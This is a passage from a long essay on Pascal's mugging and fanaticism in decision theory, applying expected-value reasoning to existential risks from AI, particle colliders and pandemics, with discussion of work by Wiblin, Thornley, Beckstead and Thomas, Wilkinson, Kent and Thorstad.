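Many ordinary activities offer a small probability of a large benefit, and they are not all swindles. Wiblin (2012), in *If elections aren’t a Pascal’s mugging, existential risk shouldn’t be either*, gives the example of volunteering in an American presidential campaign. He puts the chance that one volunteer swings the result between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. He had never heard anyone rule out volunteering merely because it combines a low probability with a high payoff, though people may think it is a waste of time for other reasons.

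Wiblin guesses that a talented person who devoted a career to averting a major global catastrophe would have a chance of success only "an order of magnitude or two lower" than the election figure, or between about one in a million and one in a billion. The election figure starts from vote totals and the number of campaigners, but Wiblin offers no such basis for the career figure and asks readers who doubt it to grant it for the sake of a short post. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, such a career saves between 8 and 8,000 of them in expectation. Saving 8,000 would make it an excellent career even if future generations count for nothing, but if the number is closer to 8, a doctor might do as well.

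People also prepare carefully for dangers that remote. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and a failure that leads to a fatal crash happens less than once in a million flights. Airlines still make pilots practise for engine failure in simulators, and crews plan for it before every take-off. Most pilots will never need the plan, but passengers don't regard this preparation as a case of Pascal's mugging.

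The comparison has limits. A rehearsal takes little effort, and with millions of flights a year the habit of rehearsing will almost certainly save somebody. In an online discussion that began with the question *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, one participant noted that people meet most unlikely dangers with something like a seat belt or an insurance policy, and asked how large the chance of success must be before someone should give up a whole career for it. Pascal asked people to change how they live, and it is reasonable to want better odds before doing that than before fastening a seat belt.

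How small a probability looks also depends on how we divide up the activity. Suppose that crossing a road without looking carries an 8 in a million chance of serious injury. Someone who dismissed that risk each time, and crossed one road a day for seventy years, would have about an 18 percent chance of at least one such injury. Wiblin makes a similar point against ignoring all probabilities below a fixed cut-off. Under such a rule, one person might have to turn down a project that a hundred people together, with about a hundred times the chance of success, ought to accept.

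That argument assumes that each person's effort adds to the chance of success. This is roughly true in an election, where a hundred volunteers can win more votes than one, but not with Bostrom's mugger. He either has magical powers or he doesn't, and a hundred people giving him their wallets doesn't make it more likely that he does. They would lose a hundred wallets for the same 10⁻¹⁶ chance that he is honest. It seems better to identify a mugging by asking whether many people doing the same thing would have a good chance of success, or would all be relying on the same unlikely claim, than by looking only at the size of the probability.

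### A high risk does not settle it

People who work on AI safety often answer the charge by saying that the danger is not remote at all. Ord puts the existential risk from AI at 10 percent over the next century, and nobody ignores a 10 percent chance of disaster. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, rejects this answer, although he shares the concern about AI and is one of the two authors of the cost-benefit case for preventing catastrophe. ("P(doom)" is slang for the baseline risk.)

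He imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads in return for your wallet. You point out that this looks like a Pascal's mugging, and the stranger replies that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50 percent. The stranger is right about the chance of hell, but that gives you no reason to hand over your wallet. Your decision should depend on the probability that handing it over would change how the coin lands, which is minute however likely hell is.

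Thornley's point about the coin seems right. His view that individuals have a fair chance of averting an AI catastrophe is harder to assess. He argues that the outcome is still open, and that his readers are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. But many people with other demands are about as close to those presidents, and few of them have changed a national policy. He gives no figure, saying only that the chance is far better than "1 in a bajillion", which could still be very small.

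Some readers answered that Thornley had the wrong audience in mind. People who cite a high baseline risk are often arguing about what a government should do, and a government has far more power over the outcome than a single citizen. The inference from "the risk is high" to "you can reduce it" is doubtful for a graduate student choosing a career but much safer for the United States, which can fund large-scale research and regulate the companies that build the systems.

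Another reply was that small contributions add up. If 10,000 researchers each lower the risk by one in a million, together they lower it by one percentage point. If each refused because one in a million seemed negligible, that reduction would be lost. This is a good answer to the extent that the work accumulates. Safety research probably falls somewhere between voting in an election, where contributions add up, and paying Pascal's mugger in the alley, where they don't. More researchers can test more ideas, but if the whole field has misunderstood the problem, adding researchers may achieve little.

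A participant in *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* observed that a small chance of averting disaster comes with a small chance of causing it, and that many people in AI safety believe some respected projects in their own field make matters worse, though they disagree about which ones. If a career has a 1 in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 0.9 in a million chance of causing one, it lowers the net chance of catastrophe by only 1 in 10 million. This is a more practical form of Diderot's objection, because an argument that leaves out rival possibilities can recommend almost anything.

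*Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) recommends that, before being swayed by a large expected loss, people have a lower bound on its probability and an upper bound on the damage, and look for other hypotheses with equal or greater expected stakes. Pascal's descendant would fail these checks, because he has no lower bound on the probability that a stranger's story about a brewery is true, and another stranger may tell him one with higher stakes. A government considering pandemics would do better, because it knows how often they have occurred and roughly how much damage they did.

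### From a pint to a public program

The probability of making a difference depends heavily on who is acting. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by Greaves and MacAskill gives the example of a funder who spends $1 billion on AI safety for a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, when the same money would almost certainly help many people now. Greaves and MacAskill consider this kind of case one of the most pressing objections to strong longtermism. If the chance is proportional to the amount spent, a $10,000 gift has a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing the catastrophe.

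Groups can hope to have a larger effect than individuals. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains why he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety. He writes that if they could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That figure counts only people now alive and assumes a cut of 0.1 percentage point. Cutting a 10 percent risk by one part in a thousand would save a tenth as many. Gowers does not say that mathematicians can achieve the reduction, and he reports that the institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman, expects an international treaty to do far more.

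Shulman and Thornley cautiously assume that a state could cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, though they think 0.5 points is a better estimate for their $400 billion package. The table compares these cases. The figures in the last column are based on a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people, and exclude anyone born later.

| Who acts, and how | Chance of averting the catastrophe | Expected lives saved |
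|---|---|---|
| A drinker buys a pint | 1 in a quadrillion | 0.000008 |
| A donor gives $10,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 |
| One person devotes a career | 1 in a billion to 1 in a million | 8 to 8,000 |
| A large funder spends $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Mathematicians take up AI safety | 1 in 1,000, if all goes well | 8 million |
| The US government spends $400 billion | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200 | 8 million to 40 million |

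Nobody has measured any of these chances, and the funder's is only an illustration. But they differ by a factor of more than a trillion, so no single verdict on "the argument from existential risk" can be right for all of them. The comparison with Pascal's wager is fair for the pint example and for any appeal to Bostrom's 10⁻²⁰ reduction in risk, but not for a government program with a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. That chance is a hundred times better than the best odds Wiblin gives a campaign volunteer.

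The cases in between depend on more than the odds. The donor's 1 in 10 billion looks Pascalian if the gift stands alone. But if it is one of 100,000 similar gifts to a fund with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the donor is contributing a proportionate share to an unlikely project, at about $12,500 for each life saved. Someone who could save a life for less elsewhere would need to count future generations to prefer the fund. Similarly, for a person choosing a career, odds of one in a million make the choice resemble other work on rare disasters, while at one in a billion the choice depends much more on people who may never exist.

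A state can reason like Pascal too. If the $400 billion package lowered the risk by only 1 in 10 million, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test by a wide margin, but a minister could still defend it by pointing to the 10¹⁶ future lives, using the same reasoning that led Pascal's descendant to buy the pint.

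## Should a tiny probability of a vast loss decide policy?

A minister who spends $400 billion on a 1 in 10 million chance of saving the future seems to be making a mistake, but the mistake is hard to identify. The usual answer is fanaticism, which in decision theory is the view that any sure good is worse than some tiny chance of a sufficiently greater good. Few people are comfortable with this view, but the known ways of avoiding it also have consequences that are hard to believe.

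Fanaticism is the view that for every probability, however small, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better than saving one life for certain. Anyone who maximizes expected value and sets no limit on how valuable an outcome can be is a fanatic, because for them a gamble with probability *p* is better whenever it would save more than 1/*p* lives. Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, imagines a charity with a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ people, which is worth ten lives in expectation. But a person can reject expected value and still be a fanatic. Someone who greatly dislikes risk, for example, might accept the same odds only for a prize of 10¹⁰⁰ lives.

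### The devil's offers

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, explain why fanaticism is hard to avoid. In their example, you are on your deathbed, holding a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket good for ten years, which works with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999². Each new ticket is good for ten times as many years as the last and is only 0.1 percent less likely to work. You keep accepting until you have made 50,000 trades.

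| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 99.0% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

You die that night, which was predictable. Each trade looked good, but by making all of them you gave up a certain year of life for almost nothing.

There are only three ways to respond. You can be reckless (Beckstead and Thomas's word for fanatical) and accept that the last ticket is better than the first. You can be timid and hold that at some point in the series, a slight drop in probability outweighs any increase in the prize. Or you can reject transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. You could then approve of every trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last.

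A Global Priorities Institute summary of the paradox illustrates timidity and recklessness with more ordinary cases. It would be timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops. It would be reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party to celebrate a lottery win you hope for tomorrow. Most people easily avoid both mistakes. The devil's offers are harder because a series of small steps, each of which seems reasonable, connects timidity to recklessness. Making the steps smaller doesn't help. The problem also remains when the offers involve lives saved instead of years of life, so a government comparing safety programs faces the same choice.

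Beckstead and Thomas say little about giving up transitivity, though they think their argument could reasonably make someone more sympathetic to the idea. Giving it up would create a serious problem for policy. If ministers prefer each program in a series to the one before it, but prefer the first to the last, they will always prefer some other program to the one they fund.

The paradox also arises for losses. Someone who is timid about losses may refuse to exchange a small chance of a terrible disaster for a very slightly larger chance of a much milder one. They might keep a laboratory where an accident could kill a billion people rather than replace it with one where an accident could kill ten, because the milder accident is a fraction of a percent more likely. Beckstead and Thomas find this even less plausible than timidity about gains.

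### In defense of fanaticism

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson recommends the reckless answer in his paper *In defence of fanaticism*. He considers two ways to spend $2,000. Spending it on bednets would certainly prevent one death from malaria. Spending it on research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future, would have a minute chance of one day allowing infinitely many happy lives. Wilkinson's intuition, like most people's, is to buy the bednets, but he concludes that funding the research is better.

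He distrusts the intuition because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, jurors were as willing to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. These results are a reason to doubt our intuitions about small probabilities, but they don't show which way to correct them, because people also play lotteries, which suggests they sometimes give small probabilities too much weight.

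Wilkinson's better argument concerns things that should not matter to the choice. Kosonen gives a simplified version with numbers small enough to check by hand. Suppose you can save one life for certain or take a 28 percent chance of saving four, and you prefer to save the one. On a distant planet that you cannot affect, there is a 28 percent chance that nobody is living happily, and a 24 percent chance each of one, two or three happy people. Suppose also that your gamble would succeed exactly when the planet has no happy people. The table shows the chance of each total number of happy lives across both places.

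| Total happy lives | If you save the sure life | If you gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 24% |
| 2 | 24% | 24% |
| 3 | 24% | 24% |
| 4 | 24% | 28% |

The only difference between the two columns is that gambling moves four percentage points of probability from a total of one life to a total of four. Nobody who cares about the total could prefer the sure life. Yet you did prefer it before you thought about the planet, though your choice has no effect there. If the planet has a billion or more equally likely populations, the same construction works for a gamble with a one in a billion chance of success. So anyone who refuses such gambles must let their uncertainty about a place they can't reach change what they ought to do here.

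Wilkinson's example is ancient Egypt, and it does not need the coincidence between the gamble and the planet. His second example is the Indus Valley civilization, about which archaeologists still have much to learn. Someone who rejects fanaticism may have to prefer the gamble while uncertain how well life went there, yet know that years of research would change their mind, whatever it uncovered. Wilkinson thinks this is more absurd than fanaticism.

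This is a serious objection to any rule against long shots, but fanatics have a very similar problem. In the St. Petersburg game, you toss a coin until it lands heads, and you save 2ⁿ lives if that takes *n* tosses. The expected number of lives saved is 1 + 1 + 1 and so on without end, so a fanatic who maximizes expected value prefers the game to any fixed number of lives. Suppose they own a ticket to an improved game that saves one extra life. Once the game ends, their ticket will be worth some finite number of lives, perhaps nine, and they would rather swap it for a fresh ticket to the ordinary game. They know before the first toss that they will want to swap, whatever the result. Kosonen shows that they might even pay $50 now to stop themselves from paying $100 for the swap later, when they could have kept the better ticket for nothing.

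Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, examined the principles behind arguments like Wilkinson's, and some of those principles conflict when a game can have infinitely many outcomes. Wilkinson replies in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that the argument from Egypt survives. One way to save it is to apply the principle about distant places only where events there are independent of the gamble. That may be right, but fanatics can no longer claim that only they have consistent principles.

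Fanaticism also leads to Pascal's original wager. If any finite good is worse than a tiny chance of some larger finite good, it is also worse than the same chance of an infinite one. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure that infinite value is impossible, and are right. They could build a utopia, but if they were fanatics they would probably devote nearly all their resources to looking for infinite value instead, and continue even as evidence against it mounted, because they could never be completely certain that it was impossible.

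### Ignoring small probabilities

Many people first respond that some probabilities are too small to bother with. Bradley Monton defends this view in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), where he argues for treating very small probabilities as zero whatever the stakes. One of his reasons is that we each live only once and for a short time, so we can't expect our long shots to average out. Wilkinson replies that this reason suits choices about one's own life better than moral choices, since many people make moral choices and some of their long shots will succeed. His reply works well for separate gambles, such as research on a thousand different diseases, but is less convincing when everyone is betting on the same unlikely event.

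Nicholas Smith offers a more practical reason for ignoring tiny probabilities. Nobody can calculate probabilities exactly, so a usable rule must allow some margin of error around zero. Wilkinson objects that the rule would then need its own margin of error. If we may ignore anything below *ε*, we may also ignore anything below 2*ε*, then 3*ε*, and eventually everything. Smith seems to prefer a cut-off that varies with the gamble, which need not rule out fanaticism.

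Proposals for a fixed cut-off differ enormously. The naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000 in the eighteenth century, while Monton suggests about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Buffon's figure would rule out the funder whose $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe, but not the US government's 1 in 1,000 chance. Monton's would not rule out either of these, or even buying the mugger's pint, which had a 1 in a quadrillion chance of saving humanity.

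Deciding which probabilities to ignore is also a problem. Pruss (2022) describes a lottery that pays a whole number of dollars, chosen at random between −1 and some very large number. The lottery is obviously worth playing. But if there are a million possible prizes, each has a probability of one in a million, and anyone who ignores such probabilities has nothing left to evaluate. Similarly, any exact death toll from a pandemic, such as 2,000,001 or 2,000,002, is very unlikely.

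Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version called tail discounting, which ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at either end, except to break ties. This handles Pruss's lottery, but it makes too much depend on the exact cut-off. A chance just below the cut-off of creating 10⁸⁰ happy lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one life, even if the two chances differ by a trillionth of a percent. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise way of ignoring small probabilities either gives verdicts much like the fanatic's or makes people's preferences circular.

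*Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen, 2024) shows that people who ignore small probabilities can also lose money for nothing. Suppose an agency ignores chances below 1 in 10,000. It prefers program A, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a million people, to program B, which saves 100 people for certain. But the legislature has a 1 in 20 chance of approving either program. Until it votes, A has a 1 in 20,000 chance of saving anyone, so the agency ignores that chance and pays a fee to switch its application from A to B. If the vote succeeds, A's chance is 1 in 1,000 again, and the agency pays another fee to switch back. If the vote fails, it has wasted the first fee. Either way, it would have done better to leave the application alone.

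For existential risk, it also matters whether the agency applies its cut-off to the baseline risk or to one person's effect on that risk. A baseline risk of 1 percent is above any sensible cut-off, but one person's effect on it may be below. Wiblin raised this difficulty about projects that need many people. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, considers letting people count what they could achieve together.

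### Putting a ceiling on value

The other main response is to keep every probability but limit how good or bad an outcome can be. Suppose that saving *N* lives is worth *N*/(*N* + 10 billion) of the greatest possible value. One life is then worth about one ten-billionth of the maximum. Saving 10¹⁶ lives is worth almost all of it, and saving 10⁵² is worth hardly any more. The mugger's pint, which was worth ten lives before any allowance for later extinction, is now worth a hundred-thousandth of a life, and he can hardly improve his offer by claiming that more future lives are at stake. A government's 1 in 1,000 chance of saving humanity is still as good as saving about ten million people for certain.

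This result seems attractive, but it depends on where the ceiling is. If we raise the ceiling from 10 billion to 10¹⁶, the pint is worth about five lives again. With the ceiling at 10 billion, saving all 10¹⁶ future lives is only a little more than twice as good as saving the eight billion people alive now, which removes much of what made existential risk special. Someone who adopts the lower ceiling to escape the mugger can no longer agree with Parfit that losing the last 1 percent of humanity is far worse than losing the first 99 percent.

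A ceiling also makes the value of what we do depend on how much good there already is. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if countless people lived splendid lives in remote galaxies long ago, the world may already be near its maximum, and ending extreme poverty on Earth would then have only trivial value. They also compare two coin tosses. The first gives you ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails, while the second gives you 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If ten billion years is close enough to the ceiling, a ceiling implies that you should choose the first toss to avoid the extra second. Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* adds that a ceiling on total value can favor options that are better for no one and worse for some.

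Economists met a similar problem in climate policy. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman proved a "dismal theorem" that, under certain assumptions, society should give up an unlimited share of its present income to guard against a disastrous future. Suppose that each time future consumption halves, an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable, while the chance of falling that far only halves. Each further halving then adds twice as much to the value of protection as the one before, so the sum has no limit. Weitzman avoided an infinite answer by putting a finite value on the survival of civilization, but the answer then depended heavily on that value. William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only in special cases, where the chance of disaster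 shrinks slowly enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the chance in the example fell to a tenth with each halving of consumption, the sum would be finite. People also accept small risks of death for modest gains, so they don't seem to treat ruin as infinitely bad.

Being unsure which moral theory is right may not help either. Beckstead and Thomas show that if people maximize expected value across the moral theories they find credible, a theory that sets no upper limit on value will make their choices reckless, even if they think it is probably false. Tarsney thinks, according to a summary of his *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, that people who doubt fanaticism should prefer a permissive position, on which some long shots are neither better nor worse than the safe option. A minister could then take or decline the 1 in 10 million chance without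 being irrational. That seems a reasonable view of individual choices, but it is less useful to a finance ministry, which still has to decide.

### The collider and the Moon

Some decisions depend on very small probabilities. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider began operating, some people feared it might create a "killer strangelet". A strangelet is a small lump of strange matter, a hypothetical substance that contains strange quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary atoms. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might fuse with nearby nuclei and grow until it consumed the Earth. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think this impossible. They also had evidence from nature, because cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it.

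Two groups used such observations to calculate upper bounds on the risk over the collider's planned ten years. Wit Busza and colleagues used the survival of the Moon. Their bounds ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on how cautious their assumptions were about the way strangelets form and move. Arnon Dar and colleagues used the rate at which astronomers see stars explode, since strangelets from space should destroy stars too. Their bounds were 1 in 50 million for a sudden catastrophe and 1 in 500,000 for one that took up to a billion years.

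In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent mainly objected to what these physicists counted as safe. The 1 in 50 million bound already allowed 120 expected deaths, and 1 in 100,000 allows 60,000. In an earlier draft, Busza's group wrote that a bound of 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar's group wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. If the true risk were as high as their bound of 1 in 50 million per decade, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63 percent.

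Busza's group withdrew its reassurances after Kent criticized them, and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. It still considered the theoretical arguments sufficient. But as Kent understood it, the US government had authorized the experiments partly because of the first draft. In 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to that draft.

To find a better standard, Kent looked at how governments limit exposure to radiation. He concluded that a comparable rule for catastrophes would allow a risk of no more than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even if it ignored future generations. Dar's main bound is two million times higher. Kent contrasts his limit with a remark attributed to Arthur Compton, a leader of the atomic bomb project, who reportedly said he would have stopped the first test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million. Given the world's population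 in 1945, that chance amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the calculations, thought Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head".

Kent's standard is much easier to defend than Compton's, at least in peacetime. But the Moon's survival sets only an upper limit on the risk, which could be zero, so the 120 deaths are not a forecast. Reaching 10⁻¹⁵ by observation alone would also be very hard. Most of the reassurance has to come from theory, which raises the question of how far anyone should trust a theoretical argument.

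### When the safety argument is wrong

Suppose that a careful report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe, *A* the claim that the argument is sound, and ¬*A* the claim that it is flawed. The full probability is:

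P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|¬*A*) P(¬*A*)

In their example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe:

P(*X*) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 0.000001

The corrected probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report contains a mistake. The same correction would hardly change an estimate of 10 percent.

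The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. One study of biomedical papers estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers escape retraction. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 or 2 percent of cases, though lives depend on it. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. Bostrom's figure for the value of reducing existential risk was also wrong, by a factor of ten billion.

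Ord and colleagues suggest checking the theory, the model and the calculations separately. If the theory has a 99.9 percent chance of being adequate, the model has a 99 percent chance of being adequate given the theory, and the calculations have a 99.9 percent chance of being right, the whole argument has a 98.8 percent chance of being sound. An argument with a 1.2 percent chance of failing can't by itself establish that a risk is one in a billion.

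The same reasoning applies to the collider. If Dar's bound has a 1 in 1,000 chance of resting on a mistake, and a mistake would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the bound rises from 1 in 50 million to about 1 in a million, and the expected deaths it allows rise from 120 to about 6,100. But the 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster after a mistake is very hard to justify. If the argument about exploding stars turned out to be wrong, we would be back where we were before anyone made it, when few physicists thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the machine would destroy the planet. If we put that chance at one in a billion instead, the correction adds almost nothing to the bound.

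The formula is therefore more useful for questioning a very low estimate than for producing a new one. It also shows how much a second, independent argument for safety would help. If the second argument is as reliable as the first, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of disaster when both are flawed is still 1 in 1,000, flaws add only one in a billion to the risk. The collider had both a theoretical argument and an observational one, which is much better than having either alone. However, they were not fully independent, because the observational argument, a calculation from the Moon, also relied on assumptions about how strangelets behave.

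### What Kent asks for now

Kent returned to the dispute in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*. He thinks the collider's defenders would meet much stronger resistance today because research institutes now study existential risk. But he does not want every new hypothesis about doom to paralyze research, so he sets the three conditions that the mugger's story about the brewery failed: a lower bound on the probability, an upper bound on the impact, and a survey of rival hypotheses.

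The collider debate had no lower bound on the probability of disaster either. Kent's estimate of 120 expected deaths came from an upper bound, and the true figure could have been zero. Under the conditions he later set out, that estimate was not enough to justify canceling the experiment. It did justify asking for a better analysis before the collider was switched on, which was much of what he had wanted.

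The upper bound on impact stops an advocate from claiming a larger loss whenever someone doubts its probability. For the collider, that bound depends mostly on whether future people count. Kent takes a bound of 1 in 50,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth, which allows about 100,000 expected deaths among people now alive. Including future generations raises that to very roughly 10¹³. A regulator has to choose which number to use before deciding how much to spend on safety.

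Kent then applies his conditions to a worry of his own. He suspects that there is physics beyond quantum theory, and he sees a 1 percent chance that a certain kind of it will make computers much more powerful in the medium term. If so, he would prefer humans to discover it while they can still influence how AI develops. He admits that he can't definitively answer the questions his conditions raise, such as how likely anyone is to find the new physics in time. He thinks the research would deserve support even if his probabilities were a thousand times too high, unless the problem of Pascal's mugging means that we should scale down the stakes.

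That exception matters a great deal, because 1 percent divided by a thousand is 1 in 100,000 and the figure is one physicist's judgment. The survey of rivals helps a funding agency more than another attempt to refine that figure would, because an agency with money for one program can ask whether the same sum would do more against pandemics.

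## How much is gained by lowering the risk?

Someone who maximizes expected value and gives future people full weight still has to estimate how many of them a policy would save. Bostrom multiplied his tiny reduction in risk by 10¹⁶ lives, the number the Earth could support over a billion years. But a policy that averts one catastrophe leaves humanity exposed to later ones. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, grants the ethics behind such calculations but argues that their results are still too high, often by many orders of magnitude. He disputes their assumptions about how long humanity will last and how many people there will be. For simplicity, he treats every existential catastrophe as extinction.

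### Ten million centuries

Period risk is the risk of catastrophe within one period, such as a century. Cumulative risk is the risk that it happens at least once over many periods. If the risk is *r* in each of *N* centuries, then:

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ

If the risk of existential catastrophe is *r* in every century, the chance of surviving *N* centuries is (1 − *r*)ᴺ. Several published estimates put the risk for this century close to 20 percent. If it stayed at 20 percent, the chance of surviving a billion years, or ten million centuries, would be a decimal point followed by more than 960,000 zeros before the first nonzero digit.

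For humanity to have a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting a billion years, the size of Bostrom's reduction, (1 − *r*)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ must equal 10⁻⁸, so *r*, the risk per century, must be about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, or less than two in a million. (Thorstad gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, which corresponds to a chance of 10⁻⁷, but the difference doesn't affect his argument.) Ord's estimate for this century, one in six, is about 90,000 times higher. A tiny change in cumulative risk can therefore require an enormous fall in period risk, mostly in centuries that nobody alive can control.

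Ord replied in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Three mistakes* that Bostrom's policy only has to get humanity past the present danger. The policy does not have to cause the later fall in risk, as long as there is some chance that risk will fall for other reasons. Such low risks occur in nature, since the nautilus family has survived for 500 million years. Ord suggested that a one in a million chance of such a fall would be enough, and thought the true chance was much higher.

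He is right about what the policy has to do, but the calculation should still include the probability of there being 10¹⁶ future lives. If that probability is one in a million, the possibility adds 10¹⁰ lives to the expected future. Bostrom's reduction in risk then gains 100 expected lives from it, rather than the 100 million Bostrom counted.

### Why a high risk can weaken the case

Background risk is the existential risk that remains from all sources other than the one being reduced. A government that prevents an engineered pandemic has done nothing about nuclear war, and both dangers may return in the next century. Thorstad works out what follows in *High risk, low reward* (2023), using a simple model that he takes from Ord. Every century is worth the same amount, *v*, and carries the same total risk, *r*. The expected value of the future is then:

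*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20 percent a century, this comes to 4 centuries. At 1 percent it is 99, and at 0.1 percent it is 999.

Suppose a policy removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by *fr*. If humanity survives, it gains this century and the expected future after it, which are together worth *v*/*r*. The policy is therefore worth *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which doesn't depend on the level of risk. Halving the risk is worth half a century whether the risk is 20 percent or 2 percent. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one century.

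Measuring the reduction in percentage points weakens the case for people who think the risk is high, because the same reduction is worth less when the risk is higher. Lowering the risk by an amount *d* is worth *dv*/*r*, where *v* is the value of a century and *r* is the risk per century. One percentage point is therefore worth a full century if the risk is 1 percent, but only a twentieth of a century if it is 20 percent. In Bostrom's first calculation, a century holds a billion lives, so his reduction of 10⁻⁸ is worth 1,000 lives if the risk is 1 percent a century and 50 if it is 20 percent.

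People usually argue the reverse. Campaigners cite a high risk to show that the problem is urgent, and skeptics cite a low one to show that it isn't. Ord had noticed the same reversal in his book *The Precipice*.

Lowering the risk is worth more if the future improves, but mainly when the risk is already low. Suppose a century's value grows with the square of its position, counting this century as the first, so that the tenth is worth a hundred times as much as this one. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 49,950 present centuries if the risk is 0.2 percent per century, but only 4.5 if it is 20 percent. If every century is instead worth the same and the risk is 20 percent, even cutting it by a tenth in every century forever is worth only five-ninths of a century.

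### The price of biosecurity

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, found that reducing the risk of human extinction could be more cost-effective than reducing smaller biological risks. They imagined a $250 billion program that removes 1 percent of the risk of extinction from biological causes. They also assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, which puts 10¹⁶ years of life at stake. If the biological risk is 0.5 percent a century, the cost of saving one year of life is:

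$250 billion / (0.005 × 10¹⁶ × 0.01) = $0.50

Thorstad replaced the fixed million years with a future whose expected length depends on the total risk, *r*. If *b* is the biological part of that risk, removing 1 percent of *b* in every century adds 10¹² × 0.01*b*/[*r*(*r* − 0.01*b*)] life-years. Removing that 1 percent in this century alone adds 10¹² × 0.01*b*/*r*. The table gives the resulting cost per life-year for three ranges of biological risk.

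| Biological risk per century | Original estimate | Total risk 20%, cut in every century | Total risk 20%, cut this century only | Total risk 1%, cut this century only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | $0.13 to $0.50 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 | $25 to $50 |
| 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 7,000 | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |
| 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million | $3,000 to $150,000 |

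Two of these figures are corrections of errors in Thorstad's tables. He prints $5.00 where the formula gives $0.50, and $13 where it gives $25, because the biological risk cannot exceed 1 percent in total.

Thorstad compares these costs with those of the best global health charities, about $100 per life-year. Many governments will pay tens of thousands of dollars per life-year. In the top row, the program is a bargain for a government in every column, but it clearly beats the charities only in the original estimate and at a total risk of 1 percent. In the bottom row, with a total risk of 20 percent and a cut in this century only, it is too expensive by either standard.

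Nobody has measured what $250 billion would achieve. If it removed 10 percent of the biological risk, every figure in the table would fall by about a factor of ten. The differences between columns are more informative than the figures themselves. The cost is 2,000 times higher for a cut in risk this century, with total risk at 20 percent, than in the original estimate.

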